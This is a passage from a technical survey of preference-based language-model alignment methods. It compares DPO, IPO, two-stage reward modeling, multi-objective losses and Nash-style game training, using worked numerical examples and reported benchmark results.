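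These distances matter most when the labels are one-sided. If every label favors A over B, the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, for any β. Calandriello and colleagues cite this kind of weak regularization as a reason for IPO. If A and B are the only responses and equally common in the data, IPO stops after multiplying the odds of A by e^(1/(2β)), which is 148 for β = 0.1.

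*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as one of a family of methods that apply a function to each preference probability before averaging. IPO leaves the probability unchanged. If the function were the log-odds and μ were uniform, each response's target would be its score in the Hodge decomposition, which agrees with the Bradley–Terry fit only when the Bradley–Terry model holds. These methods can therefore assign different numbers to the same response, but each still reduces the preferences about that response to a single number.

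### A policy has no room for the full matrix

A policy over n responses to a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to one, so it has only n−1 free parameters. A Bradley–Terry fit has the same number, but a preference matrix has far more, so no change of loss can make a policy store all the pairwise preferences. Given the reference policy and β, one can convert a DPO policy into scores and back without losing information.

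A training method can therefore preserve the structure of preferences only in the sense that it uses the full matrix to choose those n−1 numbers. In the 55/40/5 example, DPO and IPO both favor B, while a method that looks for a Nash policy would choose A, but all three end with a list of three probabilities.

The cycle is another example. With equal sampling, DPO leaves a reference policy of 50% A, 25% B and 25% C unchanged. But always answering C would beat that policy 54% of the time, since C beats its most common response. A method that consults the matrix during training can detect this and move the policy toward equal shares of the three responses, which no other policy beats. The final policy still won't record which way the cycle ran. (This is also why game-based training needs access to pairwise preferences throughout.)

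The limit applies separately to each prompt and each policy, so a developer who trains several policies, or one policy that also takes a user's priorities as input, has more than n−1 numbers available.

### Two kinds of misspecification

Papers on DPO use "misspecification" for two problems. The preferences may not fit any set of scores, as when they form a cycle. Or they may fit a set of scores perfectly, but the network may not be able to express those scores or the policy they imply. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies the failure of the Bradley–Terry assumption, separates this subject from work on restricted policies, and describes the effect of that failure on DPO as less studied.

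A limited network can also harm an explicit reward model. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* showed that a linear reward can fail Pareto optimality, the requirement that A rank above B if everyone prefers A. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) finds a smaller case, with one voter and three candidates. The candidates' features would let a linear reward produce any differences between their scores, but a limit on the size of its weights makes the best fit contradict the voter's ranking. The limit alone causes this failure, because a single voter's ranking contains no cycles and no disagreement between voters.

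An analyst can use closed triples to tell the two problems apart by fitting one free score per response directly to the judgments, without a network. If the free scores fit the judgments well but the policy's implicit rewards do not, the problem is in the network or its training. If the free scores also fit badly, a larger network won't help.

### A one-parameter policy that picks the wrong response

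Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study the second problem in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They assume that every response has a true reward and that judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. DPO then finds the implicit rewards closest to the true ones among those the network can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the network can't express the true rewards, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

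In the paper's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it makes all three equally likely. Increasing the odds of A over C reduces the odds of B over C by the same factor.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A's reward is 1 higher than C's, so judges choose A 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting θ to 1/β. That also makes A more likely than B, although B is the best response. The next table shows the probabilities for β = 1.

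| Training | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A–C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A–B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Exact reward model, then policy | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO reverses the ranking of the top two responses and ends with a lower average reward than the policy it started from. More data or a better optimizer won't fix this, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and exact minimization. Two-stage training uses the same one-parameter policy but does better because it first learns the rewards without the one-parameter restriction. Gopalan and colleagues point out that two-stage training can't reduce the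 average reward if the reward model is accurate.

The policy here is far more restricted than a language model, and the failure requires very uneven data, since equal sampling is enough to put B first. Still, a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so raising the probability of one response usually changes others too.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. With no restriction, these numbers could fit all the labels without any change to the policy. AuxDPO therefore penalizes any δ that would change the solution of two-stage training, using an approximation that is accurate when β is large. In the three-response example, this requires A and B to have the same δ. The extra numbers then can't account for B's lead of 1 over A, so θ has to be −0.5/β no matter which pairs are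 common. At β = 1, the policy produces B 51% of the time, which is much better than 9% but short of the 66% from two-stage training, because β isn't large enough for the approximation to be accurate.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It improved accuracy over the starting model more than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data type, though IPO did better than AuxDPO in at least one. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to chemistry.

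| Method | Accuracy after training on general preference data | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP (another variant of DPO) | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

These are large gains, especially on general preference data. They don't prove that limited networks caused DPO's errors, because the extra numbers might also absorb some of the noise in individual labels. AuxDPO is designed to reach the two-stage solution, so it should have the same faults when no single score fits the preferences. In the 55/40/5 example, it would still favor B even if it fully corrected the second kind of misspecification.

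### Which method wins when a model is too limited

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage training when either the reward model or the policy is too limited. They assume unlimited data and judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model is too limited |
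|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Both methods find the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy is too limited | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win; equal if both models can express the same score differences |

A three-response example illustrates the two unequal cases. A and B each have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. First, suppose the policy has the same form as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. Judges choose A over B half the time, and choose each of them over C equally often. Raising A above C would reduce DPO's loss by less than lowering B below C would increase it, so θ stays at zero and C keeps a third of the probability. Two-stage training with β = 0.1 moves θ far in one direction or the other, which gives up one of the two good responses but nearly eliminates C.

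Now suppose the policy can take any probabilities, but the reward model must give C the average of A's and B's scores. The fitted scores are all equal, so two-stage training leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO has no such restriction and finds the best policy, which almost never gives C.

The bottom-right cell also has an exception when the reward model and the policy have the same limits. DPO on a fixed dataset then does exactly as well as two-stage training, but online DPO, which keeps collecting labels on new responses from the policy, can sometimes beat both. Online DPO can't always close the gap in the bottom-left cell, even with a sampling scheme designed to do so.

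It is hard to know which cell a real system is in. Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train, which suggests they are weaker. OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. But the policy may have the harder task, because it has to choose each word before the rest of the response is written.

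Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it cites a source and 0 otherwise. A reward model only has to detect the citation, but a policy also has to learn which openings tend to lead to one. If the reference policy adds a citation half the time after one opening but only 10% of the time after another, then with β = 0.5 the best policy multiplies the odds of the first opening relative to the second by about 2.6, even though the reward doesn't depend on the opening.

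Shi and colleagues tested the table's predictions on safety questions with GPT-2-large, an older model with 774 million parameters. They treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO won when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also won when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being particularly weak. They suggest the same explanation for an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues in which DPO beat reinforcement learning.

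### Fewer labels for a simple reward

Even if both models are flexible enough, they may need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues consider responses of two tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and a reward in which only k of the first token's d features matter. With n comparisons, a reward model can exploit this simplicity, and its average squared error in score differences falls roughly as

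k log d / n.

DPO's error falls only as d/n. As in the citation example, the policy has to account for what is likely to follow the first token, so it can depend on features that don't affect the reward.

With 1,000 features, 50 of which matter, and a million comparisons, the two expressions are about 0.00035 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO, ignoring constants. DPO would need about three times as many comparisons to match the reward model.

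The faster rate, however, comes from an estimator that limits the reward to k features, and finding the best k among thousands is usually impractical. For a method that is practical to compute, Shi and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the error that falls as the square root of k log d / n. In the same example that bound is about 0.019, higher than DPO's 0.001. The actual error could be smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for a reward model that anyone would train in practice.

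The evidence that reward models need fewer labels therefore comes mainly from experiments. Shi and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 model as a reward model and with DPO, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell, whether the labels marked the better response overall or the safer one.

Both papers assume that true preferences come from a scalar reward. Their results are useful for choosing between DPO and two-stage training when a single score is adequate. They can't be used to determine which method is better for a population with opposed rankings or a majority cycle, because such a population has no true reward by which to judge the policies.

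### Separate preferences for conflicting objectives

Some recent work keeps more information by collecting a separate set of preferences for each objective. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each pair had two labels. Human annotators chose the summary with better quality, and the shorter summary was automatically labeled as more concise. The labels conflicted in 60% of pairs because the annotators had preferred the longer summary.

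Conflicts also seem to be common in other datasets. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that at least two objectives disagreed on 50–60% of the pairs its method selected from PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% from UltraFeedback and 58–80% from HelpSteer. These are not rates for the full datasets, because the method tends to select conflicting pairs. It favors pairs with large errors, and no policy can agree with every objective on a conflicting pair.

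The simplest way to use separate sets is to compute a DPO loss for each objective and minimize a weighted sum. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.8 and conciseness 0.2, and the two labels conflict on a pair. Considered alone, that pair contributes

−0.8 log σ(g) − 0.2 log σ(−g),

where g is the implicit reward of the higher-quality summary minus that of the shorter one. This is smallest when σ(g) = 0.8. DPO would learn the same gap from a single pooled dataset in which 80% of the labels favored the higher-quality summary. A weighted sum of DPO losses is therefore another Bradley–Terry fit, and with an unrestricted policy it has all the limits of one.

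With separate sets, the developer can choose the exchange rate between objectives by averaging the loss within each set and then applying the weights. In the earlier example of accuracy and politeness, that rate depended on how many labels of each kind there were. The developer can also distinguish a pair on which the objectives conflict from one on which annotators had no clear preference, which isn't possible with pooled labels.

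Separate sets of labels can also remove some cycles, such as those that researchers built from UltraFeedback by comparing each pair on a different quality. Each quality can then have its own score, with no cycles.

A training step that reduces a weighted sum of the losses can make the less important objective worse. RACO, a method from Chen and colleagues, starts from the weighted step and adds a correction toward the objective that would otherwise improve least. It limits each objective's share of the correction to the weight the developer gave it, because an unlimited correction could favor the less important objective too strongly.

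The correction improved the results in the paper's experiments. With Llama-3.1-8B and a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three training methods tested improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. In a second task, which balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of other methods, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons across four models. With lower weights on helpfulness, its win rate was sometimes below 50%, and as low as 43%.

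Chen and colleagues prove that wherever RACO settles, the weighted loss is also at a critical point, where its gradient is zero. With an unrestricted policy, this loss has only one critical point, the pooled Bradley–Terry fit. RACO's advantage must therefore come from the path training takes with a real network, where the loss can have many critical points and training may stop before reaching any of them.

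The extra information comes from the separate labels, not from skipping the reward model, since two-stage training could also use them by fitting one reward model per objective. Each policy that RACO trains still has n−1 numbers per prompt. Chen and colleagues trained policies with five different weightings, and comparing them shows more about the trade-off than any single policy can. Keeping the objectives separate doesn't help if preferences form a cycle within one objective, because each objective still has its own DPO loss and therefore its own scalar scores.

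## Training against a pairwise preference model

DPO, IPO and two-stage training all reduce each response to one number before or during training. Other methods instead train a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a judge is to prefer the first. They query this model throughout training, so they can estimate any entry of the preference matrix when they need it.

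### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set training up as a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. The Nash policy is the solution of

max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)].

In words, it is the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy guarantees 50%. A candidate only needs to be tested against opponents that always give the same response, since any other opponent's win rate is an average of theirs.

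Suppose response A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. If every pair is sampled equally often, the average win rates are 0.65 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first, with scores of 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. A policy trained on those scores with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy answers A about 98% of the time. A policy that always answers C would beat it 60% of the time.

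The Nash policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. If it uses all three responses, each must win half the time against the policy, or an opponent could exploit the difference. Each response's advantage over the policy must therefore be zero. A's advantage is 0.4b − 0.1c, so c must be four times b. C's advantage is 0.1a − 0.1b, so a must equal b. The Nash policy therefore gives A and B one sixth each and C two thirds.

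In any three-way cycle, a response's share of the probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets most of the probability because A's lead over B is large. If A beat B 99% of the time instead of 90%, A's own share would fall from 17% to 14%. This is odd, since A gets a smaller share by winning more often. A Bradley–Terry fit never lowers a response's score for winning more often.

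### Majority support or average support

The two approaches can also disagree when there is no cycle. In the 55/40/5 example, A wins 55% of its comparisons against each of B and C, so the Nash policy always answers A, while the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

The case for A is that a majority prefers it to every alternative. If users compare the trained model with any rival, they will prefer the rival at most 45% of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry order, this result also doesn't depend on whether C is available.

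People prefer B to a random alternative 70% of the time, compared with 55% for A, which is an argument for choosing B. The Nash policy gives 45 of the 100 people their last choice every time they ask. Only the toughest opponent matters in the game, so B's 95% win rate against C has no effect on the result.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects diverse preferences better than reward maximization does and responds more smoothly when the population changes. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common. The Nash policy gives each of three responses about a third of the probability, while a policy that maximizes a reward without a penalty jumps from one response to another as the shares of the types shift. In the 55/40/5 example, however, the Nash policy would switch completely from A to B if six of the 55 people moved B above A, because B would then beat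 A by 51 to 49. The Nash policy changes smoothly inside a cycle but abruptly at a tied majority, so smoothness isn't a general reason to choose it.

### One training algorithm, step by step

Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, partly because the preference model is likely to be most accurate on responses like those it was trained on. Each player's payoff becomes its win rate minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. This penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the policy satisfies

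π(y) ∝ ref(y) × e^(P(y beats π)/τ).

IPO's solution has the same form, except that it compares y with responses from a fixed source instead of from the policy itself. In the 55/40/5 example with a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, IPO favors B, but the penalized game gives A 54% and B 41%. At τ = 0.01, A's share rises to 99%.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps with a step size η.

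1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy to form an opponent, with probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's probability of beating that opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by e^(η × that win probability), and rescale to get the new policy.

This example uses the 0.9/0.6/0.6 cycle with a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and τ = 0.1. Against the initial uniform opponent, the win probabilities are 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.50 for C. The first update moves the policy to 37% A, 30% B and 33% C. A's share keeps rising to about 47% at the ninth update, then starts to fall as C's advantage over A has more effect on the win probabilities.

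A language model has too many possible responses to carry out these steps exactly, so the practical version uses samples. It draws one response from the current policy and another from the mixture, then uses the preference model to estimate the probability that the first is preferred. It subtracts one half and the penalty from that probability, and raises or lowers the log-probability of the first response in proportion to the result. The mixture is also approximate, because the algorithm has to combine the two models' predictions one token at a time.

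### Why the last policy may not settle

Self-play, in which the opponent is simply the current policy, is an obvious alternative. Without a penalty, its update multiplies each response's probability by e^(η × its win probability). In the cycle above, this can never bring the policy closer to the Nash policy π*. Every response wins exactly half the time against π*, so one update changes the divergence KL(π*, π) by

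log(average of e^(η × win probability) under π) − η/2.

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and a policy's average win probability against itself is one half. The change is therefore never negative, and it is zero only at the Nash policy. Training circles outward from that policy, with A leading first, then C, then B.

The average of all past policies approaches the Nash policy, but using it means storing many copies of a large model. The penalty in Nash-MD removes the need for this. Munos and colleagues prove that, if the step sizes shrink suitably, the divergence between the penalized equilibrium and the latest policy after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). The proof assumes exact win probabilities and a policy that can take any form. The bound is also loose at realistic settings. With the τ of 0.008 and 10,000 updates in their experiments, it is about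 12.5, which permits almost any policy.

The penalty also changes the answer. For the 0.9/0.6/0.6 cycle with a uniform reference policy, the results are:

| Training | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores, β = 0.1 | 98% | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| Penalized game, τ = 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 53% |
| Penalized game, τ = 0.01 | 19% | 15% | 66% | 50.5% |
| Nash policy, no penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% |

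*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes solving the penalized game, making its solution the new reference policy, and repeating. Wang and colleagues prove that these solutions converge to the Nash policy of the original game. In the example with τ = 0.1, the divergence from the Nash policy starts at 0.23, then falls to 0.12 after one round and 0.07 after two. However, the policy can now drift any distance from where it started, and the game's payoffs are only estimates. The paper describes the unpenalized equilibrium as reflecting true human preferences, which is true only if the preference model is right.

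*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies the problem for policies with a limited number of parameters. It shows that a simple form of self-play is equivalent to online IPO, in which the current policy generates both responses. This method converges under the paper's assumptions, but the analysis suggests its stability may be limited, and the paper adds a stabilizing step loosely similar to the moving reference policy.

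Munos and colleagues trained policies against several opponents on a summarization task, with a larger language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time, but lost 85% of its comparisons with an ordinary RLHF policy. The self-play policy beat RLHF 49% of the time. The best mixture, which put a weight of one eighth on the starting model, beat RLHF 60% of the time. They say these results don't establish which approach is better, because the policies learned from different models and they did not fully tune each method. The comparison among opponents is more informative, since those runs shared a preference model and a penalty.

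The two objectives can differ even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. In another of their examples, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio gives the highest average reward, 0.73 against 0.69 for always giving the third. But the third response is preferred to a response drawn from that mixture 50.5% of the time. A strong penalty can link the probabilities of different responses in much the same way.

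### Building a model that compares pairs

The most direct design trains a language model to predict the winner from a single input containing the prompt and both responses. The model can represent any set of pairwise preferences, including cycles. Its prediction can also change when the responses are swapped, so developers shuffle the order in training and often average the predictions from both orders afterward. Comparing every pair among 5 responses in both orders takes 20 passes through the network. For 100 responses, it takes 9,900 passes, while a scalar reward model needs 100.

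The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced in 2024, reads each response once. It assigns the response a short list of numbers, an embedding, and computes the log-odds of a preference from two embeddings. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that (a, b) beats (c, d) are

ad − bc.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, so the order of presentation can't matter. If every response's embedding has the same second number, the score depends only on the difference between the first numbers, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If three embeddings of length one point in directions 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next about 70% of the time, forming a perfect cycle.

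Longer embeddings let the model represent more patterns of preference. If the number of responses is even and each embedding has as many numbers as there are responses, the model can reproduce any preference matrix. Practical versions use two or four numbers per embedding. Ten responses have 45 free pairwise probabilities, of which two-number embeddings can match at most 17 independently and four-number embeddings at most 30. On preference cycles built from AI ratings, the model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

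The 2024 paper also proposes a training method that averages log-odds instead of win probabilities, which slightly changes the game. In the 0.9/0.6/0.6 cycle, C's share would rise from 67% to 73%, because log-odds give the 90% win more weight relative to the 60% wins.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out that a model with two numbers per response cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. In such a model, one response beats another only if the second lies within the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle must go all the way around the circle. Yet it seems likely that some prompts will have one clearly best answer and three flawed ones that form a cycle below it. Four numbers per response can represent this pattern, but for any fixed count, some cycles still rule out an overall winner.

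The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score:

log-odds = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term from the embeddings.

A response with a high enough score beats every member of a cycle. The model still processes each response once, and another part of the network sets the size of the cyclic term for each prompt. On constructed data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, the model learned which response was dominant sooner than the General Preference Model did and reached higher accuracy.

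### Where the reported gains come from

RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the right answer from four. Built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it, the hybrid model with two-number embeddings averaged 57.63% across six domains, compared with 56.40% for the best General Preference Model and 55.93% for Bradley–Terry. The reported gain of 1.23 points is over the General Preference Model. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hybrid model led Bradley–Terry by 0.85 points, 70.95% to 70.10%.

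The authors then used each preference model to train a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy for three rounds. The standard loop, self-play preference optimization, samples five responses per prompt and shifts the policy toward those with higher average win rates against the sample. A second loop changes the relative weights of the hybrid model's two parts between rounds. GPT models judged the results.

| Preference model and loop | AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma-based | Arena-Hard, Gemma-based | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-based | Arena-Hard, Llama-based |
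|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 33.1% | 29.9% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, standard | 40.1% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model, standard | 40.3% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid, standard | 43.0% | 43.6% | 40.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8% | 46.8% | 41.9% | 44.7% |

With the Gemma-based preference models, replacing Bradley–Terry with the hybrid model adds about 3 points on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and changing the weights adds another 2 to 3. With the Llama-based models, replacing Bradley–Terry adds almost nothing on AlpacaEval and 0.9 points on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

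Cycles probably don't explain the RewardBench 2 gain. Outside the Ties domain, each item has one right answer that should beat three wrong ones, and a scalar reward model can represent that perfectly. The paper highlights the Ties domain, which has several acceptable answers per prompt, but the hybrid model's lead over Bradley–Terry there is about two prompts out of 102 with Gemma and one with Llama. Excluding that domain reduces the gain only from 1.23 points to 1.08.

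The extra parameters are a more likely explanation. The cyclic term is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average to zero, and in the Gemma-based model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). A response's cyclic term therefore doesn't average to zero over its opponents, so it works partly as a second score. Noise may also contribute. The benchmark has roughly 1,900 prompts, and each model's average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, though testing all models on the same prompts makes the differences between them somewhat more precise. Small design changes also moved the results by similar amounts. Removing the prompt-dependent scaling lowered the score by 1.14 points in one Gemma version but raised it by 0.37 in one Llama version.

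The training loop raises a separate doubt. In round t, it multiplies the scalar part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the multipliers are 2 and 0 in the first round, 1.71 and 0.29 in the second, and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. The best policies therefore came from a loop that ignored the cyclic part in the first round and gave it less than half its original weight after that. Reversing the schedule, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, lowered the Llama-based AlpacaEval result from 41.9% to 38.7%. Doubling the scalar scores in the first round also pushes win probabilities away from 50%, which makes each update larger, and larger updates alone might improve the results.

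Three controls would separate these explanations. Training a policy on Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by 2, 1.71 and 1.58 in successive rounds would test the loop. Replacing the cyclic term with a second score computed from the same embedding and scaling would test the extra parameters, because it keeps the network almost the same size but rules out cycles. Replacing the training labels with random draws from a fitted Bradley–Terry model would test the cycles. Those labels contain no true cycles, so if the hybrid model kept its lead, cycles could not be the reason for it.

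### Keeping objectives apart

A cycle can also appear because a judge merges several qualities into one verdict. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from inconsistency on a single quality and propose a method for both. They asked an AI judge to compare responses on a checklist all at once, and then on each item separately. Asking about each item separately reduced the share of prompts with cycles, but some cycles remained.

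The method builds on the Blackwell winner, which extends the Nash policy to several objectives. The policy must do as well as possible against the worst combination of opponent and objective. This makes the game harder to solve, because the minimax theorem no longer applies. Suppose response A always beats response B on accuracy but always loses to it on brevity. If the policy commits first, its best option is to give each response half the time. An opponent that always answers B then holds it to a 25% win rate on brevity. If the opponent commits first, the policy can copy it and win 50% on both objectives. With a single objective, both orders give 50%. Self-play relies on that equality, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to several objectives.

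Zhang and colleagues make the problem manageable by penalizing the opponent for moving away from the reference policy. For a given objective, the worst opponent then has a formula:

opponent(y) ∝ ref(y) × e^(−P(π beats y)/β).

The opponent is the reference policy with extra weight on responses that the current policy loses to, so there is no second model to train. The PROSPER algorithm samples responses from the current and reference policies and has the judge compare them on every checklist item. It then finds the item on which the current policy does worst against the opponent and updates the policy to improve on that item. In practice, each estimate uses only two reference responses, so the opponent is much weaker than the one in the definition of a Nash policy, which can be any policy.

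They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways, with GPT-5-mini judging the results.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Item scores merged into one reward | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| One overall verdict, worst-case opponent | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Separate items, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| Separate items, worst-case opponent | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

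Keeping the items apart added 5 points on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval, where the choice of opponent mattered more. Average accuracy on five tests of other abilities fell from 72.6% to 71.7%.

The method doesn't need a weight for each objective, but each update depends only on the item where the policy appears to do worst. One trivial or badly worded item can therefore dominate training. Noise makes this worse. If the policy does equally well on five items and each estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, the lowest estimate will be about 12 points too low on average, and training will target whichever item happened to score lowest.

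### When the cycles are noise

Critics of these methods can argue that a flexible model will fit cycles that are only noise, and so produce a worse policy. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, and A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 60%. With 30 judgments per pair, each estimate has a standard error of about 9 points, so the estimate for A against C could easily be 48%. If the other two estimates are exact, the three estimates form a cycle. The Nash policy for these estimates gives A and C a probability of 42% each and B 17%, although C is the worst response. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same estimates still ranks them A, B, C, because it combines the evidence from all three pairs.

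The damage in this example is modest, since always answering A would beat the mistaken policy only 55% of the time. More generally, if every estimated probability is within ε of the truth, the Nash policy for the estimates wins with probability at least 1/2 − ε against any opponent.

That guarantee is less reassuring for a language model, because it requires errors to be small on every response the policy could produce. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the preference model rates highly, including those it overrates. Munos and colleagues suggest this is one reason the policy trained only against the starting model did so badly against others. A scalar reward model can also overrate responses, but a pairwise model can make more kinds of errors, since it can overrate a response against one particular opponent.

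There is little evidence on cycles specifically. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, policies trained for three rounds with the General Preference Model scored 7.70 and 7.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The untrained policy scored 8.07, and policies trained in the same way with the hybrid model scored 8.11 and 8.21. This fits the objection, since the hybrid model has a separate score for the ranking. But the Llama-based Bradley–Terry policy also fell, to 7.99, and the General Preference Model may simply have been worse at ranking. The earlier experiments that deleted cycles from AI judgments are also inconclusive.

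A developer could test the objection more directly by collecting new judgments on triples where the pairwise model predicts a cycle. If the predicted cycles are noise, the log-odds from the new judgments, summed around each triple in the predicted direction, should average about zero across triples. With 50 triples and 30 judgments per pair, that average would have a standard error of about 0.09, while true cycles in which each preference holds 55% of the time would give an average of 0.60. New judges should also compare two finished policies, one trained on the pairwise model's own predictions and one on Bradley–Terry scores fitted to those predictions. If they don't prefer the first policy, modeling the cycles was not worth the extra effort, even if the cycles are real.
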